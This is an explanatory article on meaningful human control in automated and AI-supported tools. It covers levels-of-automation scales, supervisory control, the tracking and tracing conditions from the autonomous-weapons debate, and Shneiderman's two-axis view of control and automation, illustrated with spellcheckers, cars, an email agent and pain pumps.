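# Meaningful human control in AI-supported tools: user control and automated assistance

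## What do user control, automated assistance and full automation mean?

Meaningful human control is a design aim for tools that do part of a person's work, such as a camera that focuses itself, a text editor that completes sentences, or a coding agent (an AI system that takes a series of actions with software tools) that writes a program from a short request. The aim is for a person to decide what gets done, to be able to correct or stop the tool, and to be in a position to answer for the result. Engineers faced the problem of keeping people in control of autopilots, power stations and undersea robots long before modern AI, and most of the vocabulary still comes from that work.

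User control means the person using a tool can set its goal, can shape, stop and undo what it does, and has enough information to do so. Automated assistance means the tool does part of a task, toward a goal that the user sets and can change. Full automation means the tool does the whole task, including the choices, without the user's involvement.

Researchers often use "automation" on its own to mean full automation. *Impacts of machine learning on work* defines it as a system's capability to perform a task without human involvement. Calero Valdez, Heine and colleagues (2024), in *The European Commitment to Human-Centered Technology*, add that people used to do the task themselves. Both definitions depend on the idea of a task, so it helps to look at the parts of a task.

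### The parts of a task

In a drive across town, somebody sets the goal, which is the destination. Somebody gathers information from the road and traffic reports, chooses a route and speed, and acts by working the wheel and pedals. Somebody also has to check for errors, such as drifting or a wrong turning, and correct them.

In an old car the driver does all of this, but a machine can take over any one part. Dispatch software sends a courier to the next address but doesn't control how the courier gets there. A reversing camera only gathers information. A navigation app chooses the route, while cruise control holds a speed that the driver chose. A lane-departure warning checks the car's position in its lane, and a lane-keeping system also corrects it by nudging the wheel. Whether a car is automated therefore depends on which part of the task is meant.

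A thermostat is about the simplest tool that combines several of these parts. A person turns the dial to 20 degrees. A sensor measures the room temperature, and the device compares it with the setting. The device switches the boiler on when the room drops to, say, half a degree below 20, and off when it reaches half a degree above. A display shows the target and current temperatures, so the person can see whether the heating works. The dial is also an override, a control that lets the user replace the machine's choice with their own.

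The thermostat then switches the heating on and off dozens of times a day without involving the person, who would not want to be involved. The person still has control because they set the goal, can see the result and can change either. That control is easily lost. Without the display, the person cannot tell a broken boiler from a slow one. If the landlord locks the dial, the people in the room still have heating, but whoever holds the key controls it. A thermostat that learns the household's habits and picks its own target is also setting the goal, but it still counts as assistance as long as the person can see the target and change it.

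*Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) calls a machine self-sufficient to the degree that it works without outside help, and self-directed to the degree that it is free from outside control. The paper illustrates self-sufficiency with a robot vacuum cleaner that cleans a room unaided, and limited self-direction with a Mars rover that NASA's engineers controlled tightly. A thermostat is very self-sufficient but hardly self-directed. The word "autonomous" covers both qualities, although much of what people like about automation concerns self-sufficiency and much of what they fear concerns self-direction.

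Johnson and colleagues also point out that almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if one defines its task narrowly enough. A thermostat fully automates the switching of a boiler but only assists with keeping a family comfortable. The term "full automation" is therefore incomplete unless one names the automated task, and many disputes about whether a product is "really" automated are about how broadly to define that task.

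### Ten levels and four stages

For a long time, designers assigned each task either to the human or to the machine, as *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes. The best-known alternative came from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), who studied remotely controlled underwater vehicles with sensors and mechanical arms in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. A fully independent robot was not yet possible for such work, and steering every movement by hand was tedious and prone to error, so they described options in between. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not.

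The result was a scale of ten levels of automation, where each level is a step that says how much of a task the machine decides and does. Most people know it from a condensed list in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*:

| Level | Who decides and who acts |
|---|---|
| 1 | The computer gives no help; the person decides and does everything. |
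| 2 | The computer lays out all the options. |
| 3 | The computer cuts the options down to a few. |
| 4 | The computer proposes one option. |
| 5 | The computer carries out its proposal if the person approves. |
| 6 | The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts. |
| 7 | The computer acts and must then inform the person. |
| 8 | The computer acts and informs the person only on request. |
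| 9 | The computer acts and determines for itself whether to inform the person. |
| 10 | The computer decides and acts alone and ignores the person. |

Spelling correction makes the differences concrete. Suppose a writer is addressing a letter to a Mr Smyth. At level 1 the writer has a plain text editor with no dictionary. "Smyth" stays as typed, and so does every real mistake that the writer fails to notice. At level 4 the software underlines "Smyth" and proposes "Smith", and nothing in the letter changes unless the writer retypes the word. (A button that swaps in the new word on approval would make it level 5, and a menu of three or four candidates level 3.)

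At level 7, the software changes "Smyth" to "Smith" as soon as the writer presses the space bar, and highlights the change. The writer can change the name back, but someone looking at the keys may miss the highlight and send the letter with the wrong name. At level 10, the software changes the name without highlighting it and has no setting to turn the feature off, so the writer may not find out until Mr Smyth complains.

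Level 4 is plainly assistance and level 10 is plainly full automation of spelling, while level 7 is debatable. It counts as assistance if the writer can reverse the change and switch the feature off, but the definition of level 7 requires neither. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) lists spell checking among the everyday tools whose designers took care to preserve user control. They did so with features like the undo key, which the scale does not include.

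A thermostat switches the boiler without asking, and people find out what it did only if they check, which puts it at about level 8. Yet nobody feels overruled by a thermostat. This makes sense because the original three-page table covered only individual decisions. Johnson and colleagues report that its title limited it to decision making for "a single elemental decisive step", a detail that the condensed list dropped. Level 8 is therefore a fair description of one switching of the boiler, but not of who runs the heating.

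The condensed list also left out other detail from the 1978 table, which had separate columns for what the human does and what the computer does, with arrows between them. The table broke the step into six functions: requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the person about it. In the condensed list, the computer is the subject of every line, so a reader could easily conclude that the person's job simply shrinks.

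Parasuraman and colleagues also refined the scheme by dividing a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action and carrying the action out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. A spell checker that underlines "Smyth" automates the first two stages almost completely, since it reads every character and checks every word against its dictionary without asking anyone. It only proposes a decision, and it leaves the action to the user. A single level for the whole tool would average out these differences and be of little use to a designer.

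The four stages leave out setting the goal, which comes before them, and checking and correcting the result, which come after. Both were part of the task in the example of the drive across town, and they matter most for user control. A tool could fully automate all four stages, as the thermostat does, and its user could still be in charge through the ability to set the goal and override the tool.

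### The driving levels

The automation scale best known to the public is probably the one for cars. SAE International, an engineering standards body, issued six levels of driving automation in 2014, numbered 0 to 5. In Shneiderman's paraphrase, the driver does everything at level 0, and at level 1 the car handles one function, such as steering or accelerating. At level 2 the driver can have hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals at the same time. At level 3 the driver can hand safety-critical functions to the car under certain traffic or environmental conditions. At level 4 the car does all the safety-critical driving in certain areas and weather, and a level 5 car would match a human driver everywhere.

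Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels grade the automation of a single decision, while SAE's levels grade a driving system across thousands of decisions in a given range of road and weather conditions. Level 4 for a spell checker on the first scale is therefore not comparable to level 4 for a taxi on the second.

For drivers, the important boundary is between SAE's levels 2 and 3. A level 2 driver must keep watching the road even when not steering or using the pedals, while a level 3 driver may stop watching but must take over when the car requests it. Whether people can do that is an empirical question, and some specialists dislike the definition. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports that David Kaber, who studies how people work with automation, would like level 3 to involve the human more, particularly in navigating, watching the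 surroundings and monitoring the system. This disagreement is about what a level should require of the driver, which engineering alone will not settle.

### What a level number leaves out

Each level on the ten-level automation scale specifies who selects the action and who carries it out, and levels in the upper half also specify whether the tool informs the person. The same level can involve almost any degree of user control, because it doesn't specify whether the person understands the tool, has time to respond, or can reverse what it did.

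The most obvious omission is how much time the person has to intervene. In the original wording of level 6, the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it", while the condensed list gives the person "a restricted time to veto". A supervisor with ten minutes is in a very different position from one with half a second, yet both are at level 6. Johnson and colleagues also noticed that the description of this level assumes the person can stop the machine, but the table's list of functions doesn't include stopping.

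Reversibility varies just as widely within one level. A phone keyboard that changes a word and highlights it is at level 7, and so is a program that permanently deletes a folder and then displays a notice. The user can undo the keyboard's change with a tap but cannot undo the deletion.

Understanding is the hardest to assess. Merat and Louw write that designers of cars that drive themselves part of the time still need to learn how to give drivers a correct mental model (a working idea of what the car can and cannot do), keep them vigilant over long periods, and sustain their ability to take back control. A level number includes none of this, and adding it would be hard. The first item on a list of tasks for the profession from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) is inferring people's mental models, an art the list describes as "still very primitive".

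At Level 3, in the lower half of the scale, the computer narrows the options to a few, which can give it more control than the low level suggests. Suppose a recruiter receives five hundred applications and software passes on five. The recruiter chooses freely among those five but may never learn that the software rejected the best candidate. Johnson and colleagues ask who holds the power when the machine that fetches the options can also filter them and the person has no other way of knowing what they were. They conclude that the levels are not really in any order, and that task-specific dimensions would describe a machine better than a single scale. This objection is strong, especially where the person cannot inspect the rejected options. It is weaker for a spelling menu, where the writer can always type something else.

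According to EE World, one of Kaber's criticisms of levels of automation is that they "do not identify responsibility for system outcomes". In the case of the letter to Mr Smyth, the software that altered the name fits Level 7, but this does not settle whether the blame lies with the writer who did not check, the company that switched the feature on by default, or nobody.

Sheridan himself seems to have been uneasy about how the scale was received. In 2000 he remarked that the published descriptions had, "surprisingly", been "taken more seriously than were expected". Johnson and colleagues suspect that this happened because later researchers stretched a scale about one decisive step to cover all activity in complex systems. Shneiderman is harsher, calling the scale "mind-limiting" because it encourages designers to think that every gain in automation reduces human control. He admits that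 his own textbook repeated the scale. He also cites a 2012 report in which the US Defense Science Board found the levels attractive but unproductive as a scientific basis for planning development.

Some of this criticism is that the levels gave no guidance for design, but, as *Modeling Human–System Interaction* points out, the 1978 report never intended to give any. Calero Valdez and colleagues still think the levels can help developers and regulators break down complex AI systems, and other researchers have drawn up similar scales for AI agents. It is probably sensible to treat a level as what it was, a quick label for who decides and who acts in one step, and to ask about time, understanding, reversal and responsibility separately.

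### In the loop and on the loop

The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" are often confused. A person is in the loop when the machine cannot act until the person does something, such as choosing an option or approving a proposal, as at levels 1 to 5. A person is on the loop when the machine acts by itself unless the person steps in. This is clearly the case at level 6, where the person can veto an action, and also at level 7 if the person can still halt or reverse the action after being notified. At level 10, the person is out of the loop.

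The practical difference is what happens when the person does nothing. If an approver in the loop does nothing, the work stops, whereas under a supervisor on the loop it continues, mistakes included. For example, a spell checker that waits for a click won't alter the name "Smyth" while the writer is away, but one that autocorrects can do so during a moment's inattention.

Working on the loop was earlier called supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for a machine, watches it work and steps in when needed. Sheridan and Verplank proposed the idea alongside their levels of automation. The US National Research Council's workshop report *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* describes it as the human activity of initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes in systems that otherwise run automatically. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) see automation's main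 effect on people's work as turning operators into supervisors, rather than replacing them.

Driving researchers also distinguish shared control from traded control, which *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) treats as an open debate. In shared control, the driver and the machine work on the same task at once, for instance by both applying force to the steering wheel. In traded control, one hands the task to the other and later takes it back. SAE's level 3 requires traded control, which, unlike shared control, creates a moment when the car has given up control and the driver may not yet have taken over. Merat and Louw say designers still do not know enough about managing failed transfers.

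A person can also be on the loop without paying attention. The 1999 study of automation levels uses "out-of-the-loop" for a performance problem that researchers hoped to reduce by keeping operators involved, so a supervisor with a working stop button can still be out of the loop in that sense. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) had already noted that automation was creating more and more jobs with very high responsibility and very little to do. Calero Valdez and colleagues raise the same worry when they ask designers of AI systems at what point control is so far from people that they can no longer, or should no longer, take responsibility for the action.

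## What makes human control meaningful?

The phrase "meaningful human control" came from a debate about weapons, where it became urgent to ask when people are too far removed from a machine's action to be responsible for it.

### From killer robots to software

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British group that works on legal limits to weapons and helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Its *Killer Robots* (2013) called for international law to require meaningful human control over individual attacks. That year Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur, told the Human Rights Council that people should "retain meaningful control over weapons of war". According to IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*, Britain was the only one of 26 countries to call existing law sufficient.

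Human Rights Watch (2016) saw agreement emerging that meaningful human control should be central to the UN talks on autonomous weapons. In arms policy, the term meant control over a weapon's "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets.

The word "meaningful" was meant to rule out token control. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force with no human control at all. The second is that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer tells them to, with no real awareness of what is going on, does not substantively control the weapon. The second premise applies equally to a loan officer who clicks "decline" whenever a score turns red.

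Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, explicitly extended the concept of meaningful human control to civilian technology, arguing that transport accidents, medical care and abuse of personal data can affect people's lives as much as military operations do. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, cited work on truck convoys, surgical robots, smart homes, medical diagnosis and social media moderation.

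### In charge in name only

A person can be in the loop and still not control the outcome. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe several ways this happens. The person may be able to influence one part of the process but not the part that matters morally. They may lack the information or the options to do anything except press the button. Even with both, they may be unable to react properly under the circumstances, or may misjudge what the machine can do.

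This makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. Some legal liability requires only that a person caused the harm, but criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention and a real opportunity to act otherwise. Convicting the person who pressed the button would be unfair and probably difficult, and the designers never decided on this particular action. Philosophers call this problem a responsibility gap.

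Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, borrows a case from earlier work on explainable AI. Herbert, a hiring executive, uses software that recommends which applicants to reject. The software is biased against Black women, but it is accredited and Herbert has good reason to trust it, so he rejects an applicant called April. Herbert had the final say, but he doesn't deserve the blame because he didn't know he was discriminating. He also can't justify the decision, because he can't say why the software recommended rejecting her, and we can't infer his own values from the decision.

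Some philosophers deny that responsibility gaps exist because they think someone responsible can always be found. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, points out that the idea of meaningful human control would be useful even if they were right, since it would still matter that the right person has control.

### Guidance control

Policy-makers used the phrase "meaningful human control" without a theory of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven looked for one in the philosophy of free will and found it in the work of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who asked in 1998 what kind of control over an action makes a person morally responsible for it.

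Fischer and Ravizza say that a person is responsible for an action when they have "guidance control" over it, which depends on the process that led to the action, whatever caused that process. Some philosophers think responsibility instead requires a special power to escape the ordinary chain of cause and effect. On that view, handing a decision to a machine might by itself end human responsibility, because machines have no such power.

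Guidance control places two conditions on the process that leads a person to act. First, the process must respond to reasons, so that in a fairly wide range of situations the person can recognise a strong reason to act or not to act, and act on it. An agoraphobic who fully accepts that she ought to help someone in trouble outside, but is unable to leave the house, does not meet this condition. Second, the process must be the person's own, which requires her to see that her choices affect the world and that others may praise or blame her for them. Someone acting under brainwashing fails this condition, but someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin does not, because he knew he was relying on a coin and can't blame it afterwards.

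Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then treat a machine as part of the process by which people act. If a commander attacks through a drone, the drone's software is part of the decision, just as her judgement is. The two tests, responsiveness to reasons and ownership, apply to the whole system of people and equipment, and become the tracking and tracing conditions respectively.

### Tracking

Under the tracking condition, a system must demonstrably respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however much software separates people from the effects. To do that, it must also respond to the relevant facts. Kozlovski notes that writers on the subject use "reasons" broadly, to cover goals, plans, intentions, norms and values.

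The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief tracks the facts only if it would have been different had the facts been different. Consider an example updated from Jonathan Dancy. A man watching the Wimbledon final goes to make coffee, comes back, sees Federer serving for the match, and switches off, sure that Federer has won. But rain had stopped play, and the broadcaster was showing last year's final, which Federer also won. When play resumes, Federer wins this year's final too. The man's belief is true and reasonable, but he would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost, so he did not know it.

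Software can be right for the wrong reason in this way. One image classifier learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well, but researchers noticed that it relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf, so it fails the tracking condition even if every answer so far has been correct. The condition allows for some error. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system may work by probabilities, as long as someone sets a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose.

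Meeting the condition depends as much on the surroundings as on the machine. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists fails the condition on an ordinary street, but may meet it on a road with a separate lane for automated vehicles, because the car never encounters the situations it handles badly there.

### Tracing

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, and to recognize that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

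Moral philosophers have used tracing for cases like drunk driving. A driver too drunk to control the car is still responsible for a crash because he chose to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to cases involving several people and a machine. For example, a pilot may rely on a collision-avoidance system that steers the aircraft away from danger in a split second. She ought to check beforehand that the system will let her do her duty, and if she doesn't, responsibility for a bad outcome traces back to her. If she did all she could and the design was at fault, responsibility traces back to the designers, who also owe her a system she can check without undue difficulty. In both cases the tracing condition is met, because someone understood enough and knew they would be held responsible.

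This condition for meaningful human control fails when no one person both understands the system's limits and recognizes their own responsibility for its use, even if everyone acts in good faith. For example, programmers may know very well that a weapon has serious limits but not feel responsible for its use, because they assume that commanders will decide when to use it. The commanders may accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they were poorly trained.

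This also settles a dispute about timing. Some critics of autonomous weapons insist that a person must launch each attack shortly before it happens, while others reply that proper planning beforehand is enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with the second group in principle, since control can work at a distance, but they doubt that commanders could meet the tracing condition at present. Even if a rule made a general responsible, she would still need to know, among other things, whether the weapon could operate lawfully in that particular place, whether her staff could switch it off at once, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software.

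A system can meet both conditions and still be used to do terrible things. A commander who uses a weapon because she knows it cannot comply with the laws of war has it under meaningful human control, which is why we can call her a criminal.

### Four properties for designers

The requirement to "respond to the relevant moral reasons" is too abstract to guide engineers much. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, who include engineers, designers and philosophers, therefore proposed four properties that a system needs. They illustrate them with a hypothetical hiring tool that scores video interviews on facial expression, word choice and tone of voice. The employer sets the pass mark, but neither the employer nor the applicants can see how the software arrived at a score.

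The first property is an explicit "moral operational design domain". Makers of automated cars already specify the roads and conditions in which the automation should work. A moral domain also covers what the system ought to do, just as a hammer's purpose is distinct from the harm it can do to a person. Designers have to identify who has a stake, record the relevant reasons even where they conflict, and build in limits that keep the system within this domain. In the hiring case, the employer wants less discrimination and more applicants, while applicants care about how they present themselves.

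People and software also need compatible representations of the task, of who does what, and of each other's limits. A driver who thinks the car is in control while its software leaves control to the driver is in immediate danger. Designers have to decide what each side needs to represent and then check that it does. In hiring, the employer, the applicant and the software should at least use the same definition of "creativity" before anyone scores it.

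Third, a person's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability. A manager who has the final say on hiring but merely approves the software's list has authority without the ability to use it, as does a driver whose car warns them only at the last second. Designers need to give people time, information and a way to overrule the software, and employers need to train them.

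The remaining property is an explicit link between what the system does and the human decisions behind it. Anyone making a morally important choice about the system, such as where to set the pass mark, should be aware of their responsibility when they make it. An investigator should also be able to trace any outcome back to the choices that led to it, so designers and managers have to log those choices.

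Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues think that a system that entirely lacks one of these four properties is not under meaningful human control, but they don't claim that having all four guarantees it. How much of each is enough depends on the case. The properties came from structured brainstorming, and the paper illustrates them with scenarios instead of testing them on working systems, so they are best read as a well-argued checklist.

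### An email program that sends its own replies

Suppose Dana, a freelance translator, has a program that reads her email, drafts replies and sends them. For two years she has accepted nearly every job from one agency, which always gave her a week for each, and the program has learned this pattern from her sent mail. On Monday the agency asks for forty pages by Tuesday, and within a minute the program accepts the job on her behalf.

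This fails the tracking condition in the same way as the wolf classifier. The program got two years of answers right by relying on the sender, but what mattered to Dana was the deadline. A simple test is to change one fact that matters, such as the length of the deadline or whether the message really comes from the agency, and see whether the reply changes. A second test is to change one of Dana's reasons. Suppose she decides to stop working at weekends while her father is ill. If she can't tell the program this, or tells it and the replies stay the same, the program isn't tracking her reasons. Other people's reasons count too. When a client writes that his wife has died and he will pay late, a cheerful payment reminder is wrong whatever Dana's settings are.

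The easiest fix may be the equivalent of the separate lane. The program could send thank-you notes and confirm meetings by itself, but leave anything that commits Dana to a price or a date as a draft. A clumsy thank-you does little harm, so the program would need only modest reliability to send these messages itself.

No one in this case has both the technical knowledge and the sense of responsibility that tracing requires. The engineers who built the program know that it can accept contracts, but they assume that customers check their sent mail. Dana knows that she answers for what goes out under her name, but she thinks the program only deals with pleasantries, because the advertisement said it would "tidy your inbox". The programmers and the commanders were divided in the same way, though here only a translation job is at stake.

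The company could close the gap before the program sends anything by showing Dana the replies it would have sent to last month's email. She would see that it would have accepted three jobs. If she then turned it on and never limited it, Tuesday's disaster would trace back to her, much as the crash traces back to the driver's first drink. If the company had hidden what the program could do, the disaster would trace back to the company.

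### Where meaningful control and user control come apart

User control belongs to the person using the tool. The tracking and tracing conditions require only that there be suitable people somewhere in the chain of those involved with the system, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven state that these may be designers, programmers or legislators. A system can meet the conditions even if it fails to follow its operator's wishes.

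A hospital's mail server might block any message that contains patient records. This filter meets both conditions, because it responds to patients' interest in privacy, and the data officer who chose the rule knows what it catches and accepts that she will have to answer for it. A nurse who wants to send a record to a colleague's private address can do nothing about it. Most people would be happy with that in a hospital. They would be less happy if the maker of Dana's email program tuned it to recommend the maker's own services, even if its engineers understood this and its lawyers were ready to defend it. Excluding the company's commercial interest as morally irrelevant requires a judgement about which reasons are relevant, and the conditions do not supply one.

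A user can also have many controls, or even full control, without the tool being under meaningful human control. Dana's program might have forty settings for tone, length and timing, plus a button to recall a message within thirty seconds. If she can't tell which setting led it to accept the job, these controls don't help her track anything. She also lacks full user control, which includes the information needed to use it. But even full user control isn't always enough. If Dana understands the program thoroughly and can stop it at any time, but believes the maker is responsible for what it writes, while the maker believes she is, nobody meets the tracing condition.

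### Is the term too vague?

Article 36 asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks, but others soon shortened the phrase to "meaningful human control". UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted that the shortened phrase could mean control over weapon systems, their critical functions, or single attacks. Liu and Xu report that the United States has criticised the term as subjective and ambiguous, and that the term still has no universally accepted definition. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, worries that attempts to apply it are diverging.

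In a post published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2018), the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof criticized the debate for typically focusing on the operator and the weapon at the moment of use. These discussions also assume that humans actually controlled weapons in the past, which needs checking.

Article 36 responds to the criticism that "meaningful human control" is vague by saying it uses the phrase as a "placeholder" for the recognition that some human control is necessary. That makes sense for a campaign, because governments could agree that something was worth protecting before they agreed on exactly what, and the law has long used similarly open terms, such as "reasonable care". The phrase does have some content, since it clearly excludes pressing a button on cue. Tracking and tracing supply much of the remaining meaning, and because they apply to the whole chain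 of people, they also address Ekelhof's point about the narrow focus on the operator.

For someone building a product, this answer is incomplete because it doesn't specify how well Dana must understand her program. Kozlovski says the framework leaves this open on purpose so that it can fit many kinds of system. That is reasonable, but someone then has to set the threshold for each tool, and a company that sets its own will be tempted to set it low.

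### Whose reasons count?

Veluwenkamp finds an ambiguity in the word "reasons". A motivating reason is whatever moves a person to act, such as the belief that it will rain and the wish to stay dry, which lead someone to take an umbrella. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting, so if it isn't going to rain, the person has no normative reason of this kind to take the umbrella. Earlier attempts to apply the tracking condition mostly had systems follow people's intentions. Veluwenkamp argues that this is a mistake, because the theory of responsibility behind the condition concerns the ability to act on good reasons, which an addict who can't stop lacks despite being strongly motivated.

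But this causes trouble for several writers who had hoped to find the responsible person by asking whose reasons the system tracks. On many moral theories, including utilitarianism, good reasons are the same for everyone, so the driver's reasons can't be told apart from the designer's. Veluwenkamp considers rejecting those theories, or going back to motivating reasons and giving up the philosophical support. He prefers to use the tracing condition alone to settle who is responsible, and the tracking condition only to specify how the system should behave.

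That seems right, and it fits the email case well. The program should have turned down the job because nobody can translate forty pages overnight, which is a good reason whoever thinks of it. Whether Dana or the company is responsible for the mistake is a separate question that depends on what each of them understood.

It does risk paternalism. Kozlovski imagines a gambling addict who tells his self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund. There are excellent reasons not to go, but should the car refuse? One reply is that designers can use the moral operational design domain to stop the car from evaluating a passenger's choice of destination. The passenger then decides where to go, but the car still won't drive across a lawn to get there. Someone must still decide which choices the car should not evaluate, and reasonable people will disagree about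 them.

### When the reasons run out

Kozlovski's main objection, that reasons sometimes don't settle what to do, would remain even if everyone agreed on whose reasons count. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of a person choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither career has to be better, and they are not exactly equal either. If they were equal, a slightly higher salary in one would settle the choice, and usually it doesn't. More information or computing power wouldn't settle it either.

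Suppose Dana is offered two jobs for the same week, a dull manual that pays well and a friend's book of poems that pays badly. It isn't clear what tracking her reasons would require of her program here. Following only good reasons doesn't settle the choice, because there are good reasons on both sides. A well-defined domain doesn't settle it either, since both jobs fall inside it. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio have proposed ranking reasons by how closely they bear on the action, so that a car lets its driver take the wheel for pleasure but takes control back when she fails to brake for an obstacle. Kozlovski replies that putting numbers on such a ranking requires a common unit for friendship and money, which may not exist.

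The tracing condition is also harder to meet. If software recommends giving an organ to one of two patients and lists her age as a reason, the doctor still can't justify the choice when other factors favoured the second patient. The doctor can at least check that none of the reasons listed was a bad one. Kozlovski thinks this may be enough for deciding about blame, but it is not enough to explain the decision to the family.

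He discusses several possible solutions without endorsing any. A designer could pick one precise meaning of "best", such as best paid, and accept that the choice is arbitrary. The software could decline to recommend anything in such cases, though it would be of little use if these cases were common. Or a person could commit to one option. In the philosopher Ruth Chang's view, this gives them a new reason to choose it and is part of how people shape their own lives.

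The best defence of the two conditions is that they were never meant to identify a single right answer. A program that accepted either of Dana's jobs would be responding to her reasons, and she could still be responsible for the choice. But if Chang is right, something has gone wrong when a program picks the manual for Dana, even if it picks well and she takes responsibility, because the choice was hers to make. The two conditions can be met even when someone else makes it. User control requires Dana to make it herself, though she needn't decide afresh every time. The program could ask her once whether friends come before fees, and act on her answer until she changes it.

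## Can a tool be highly automated and still leave the user in control?

Once Dana has told her email program to put friends before fees, it can answer most of her mail without her, and she has still made the choice that mattered to her. The ten-level scale doesn't describe this arrangement well. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, wanted a scheme that didn't force a choice between control and automation. His 2020 paper and his 2022 book, *Human-Centered AI*, replace the single scale with separate axes for human control and automation. A tool can score high or low on each, and Shneiderman wants designers to aim for a high score on both most of the time.

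Killoran and Park (2024), in *Human-Centered AI, by Ben Shneiderman*, report that the consequences of pursuing automation led Shneiderman to change his mind.

### The four combinations

Pianos and bicycles combine high human control with low automation. People play the piano largely for the pleasure of getting better at it, so a machine that played the notes for them would take away their main reason for playing.

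Digital cameras and elevators, according to Shneiderman, combine high automation with high user control. An airbag is highly automated but gives the driver little control, because it has to open in a fraction of a second and a driver who had to approve it would be too late. Pacemakers, implanted defibrillators and anti-lock brakes also combine high automation with low control. Land mines are low in both, because a buried mine does one simple thing and nobody decides whom it kills. Clocks and mousetraps are also low in both.

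Shneiderman accepts full automation when there is no time for a person to intervene, as with the airbag. Because failure is so harmful there, he asks for extremely careful design, extensive testing and continued monitoring once many people use the device. He also accepts it for predictable tasks that engineers understand well, such as changing gear. *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems* (Shneiderman, 2022) describes how early automatic gearboxes performed poorly and needed decades of refinement before they generally changed gear more smoothly and saved more fuel than people did. Drivers can still take control on a steep hill or an icy road.

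Lack of time does not by itself justify full automation. Shneiderman's list of devices that must act fast includes defensive weapons, but the same paper counts the Patriot missile system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the Iraq War, among the disasters of excessive autonomy. Having no time for human correction does not make a system more accurate. An airbag only has to detect a collision, whereas a missile battery has to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy ones. Baecker (2022), in *Human-Centered AI*, a review with the same title as the book, points to fields where human control may not be possible, and thinks that keeping AI accountable is hardest there.

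### Too much automation, too much control

Shneiderman also identifies two danger zones, excessive automation and excessive human control. His main example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. According to *AI Designed With Humans in Mind* in Issues in Science and Technology, stall-prevention software received data from a faulty sensor and kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up. The designers believed the system could not fail, so the manual didn't mention it and nobody trained the pilots to override it.

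On Shneiderman's axes, though, the aircraft seems to have been dangerous because it scored so low on control. The amount of automation probably wasn't the main problem, since an airbag is just as automatic. The pilots were pulling against the system but lacked the knowledge they needed to switch it off, and reducing the automation would have been only one way to give them more control. Relying on a single sensor was a separate, grave mistake.

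Human control is excessive when it lets people make deadly mistakes that a machine could easily prevent. A breathalyser lock stops a drunk driver from starting the car. A pilot can't engage reverse thrust until a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground. Shneiderman thinks that "human mistakes" are often design failures, and he recommends such locks to prevent them.

However, they reduce the user's control, and Shneiderman acknowledges that this can cause harm. A car that refused to go more than 20 miles per hour above the speed limit would save many lives, but it would also limit a parent racing to hospital with an injured child. Shneiderman leaves open whether cars should work this way and asks his readers whether they would buy one that did.

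### Four ways to deliver pain relief

Patient-controlled analgesia lets people recovering from surgery or with severe cancer choose how much pain medicine they get and how often. Shneiderman uses it to show that designers can build the same product with any of the four combinations of high or low automation and high or low user control.

| Control and automation | What the device does | What the patient decides |
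|---|---|---|
| Both low | A drip delivers a fixed amount of morphine at regular times. | Nothing |
| Low control, high automation | The machine picks doses from the time of day, the patient's activity and data from body sensors. | Nothing |
| High control, low automation | The device delivers medicine when the patient squeezes a trigger, and blocks doses that come too often. | How much to take and when, within limits |
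| Both high | Sensors and machine learning set the dose after a squeeze and prevent an overdose, and the device explains the limits. | When to ask for more |

Sensors can't measure how much pain a patient feels, which is a good reason to let patients trigger their own doses from a pain pump. Without limits, a patient could take a fatal dose, so the pump blocks further doses for 6 to 10 minutes after each one and also caps the total over a period of one to four hours.

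A patient who moves from the simple trigger to the most advanced design loses a decision, because the software now sets the dose. Shneiderman rates control as high in both cases, which makes sense if the patient just wants the pain to stop. Suppose instead that his daughter is visiting, and he would put up with some pain to stay awake for her. He would want a smaller dose, but he can only take the dose the software sets or go without.

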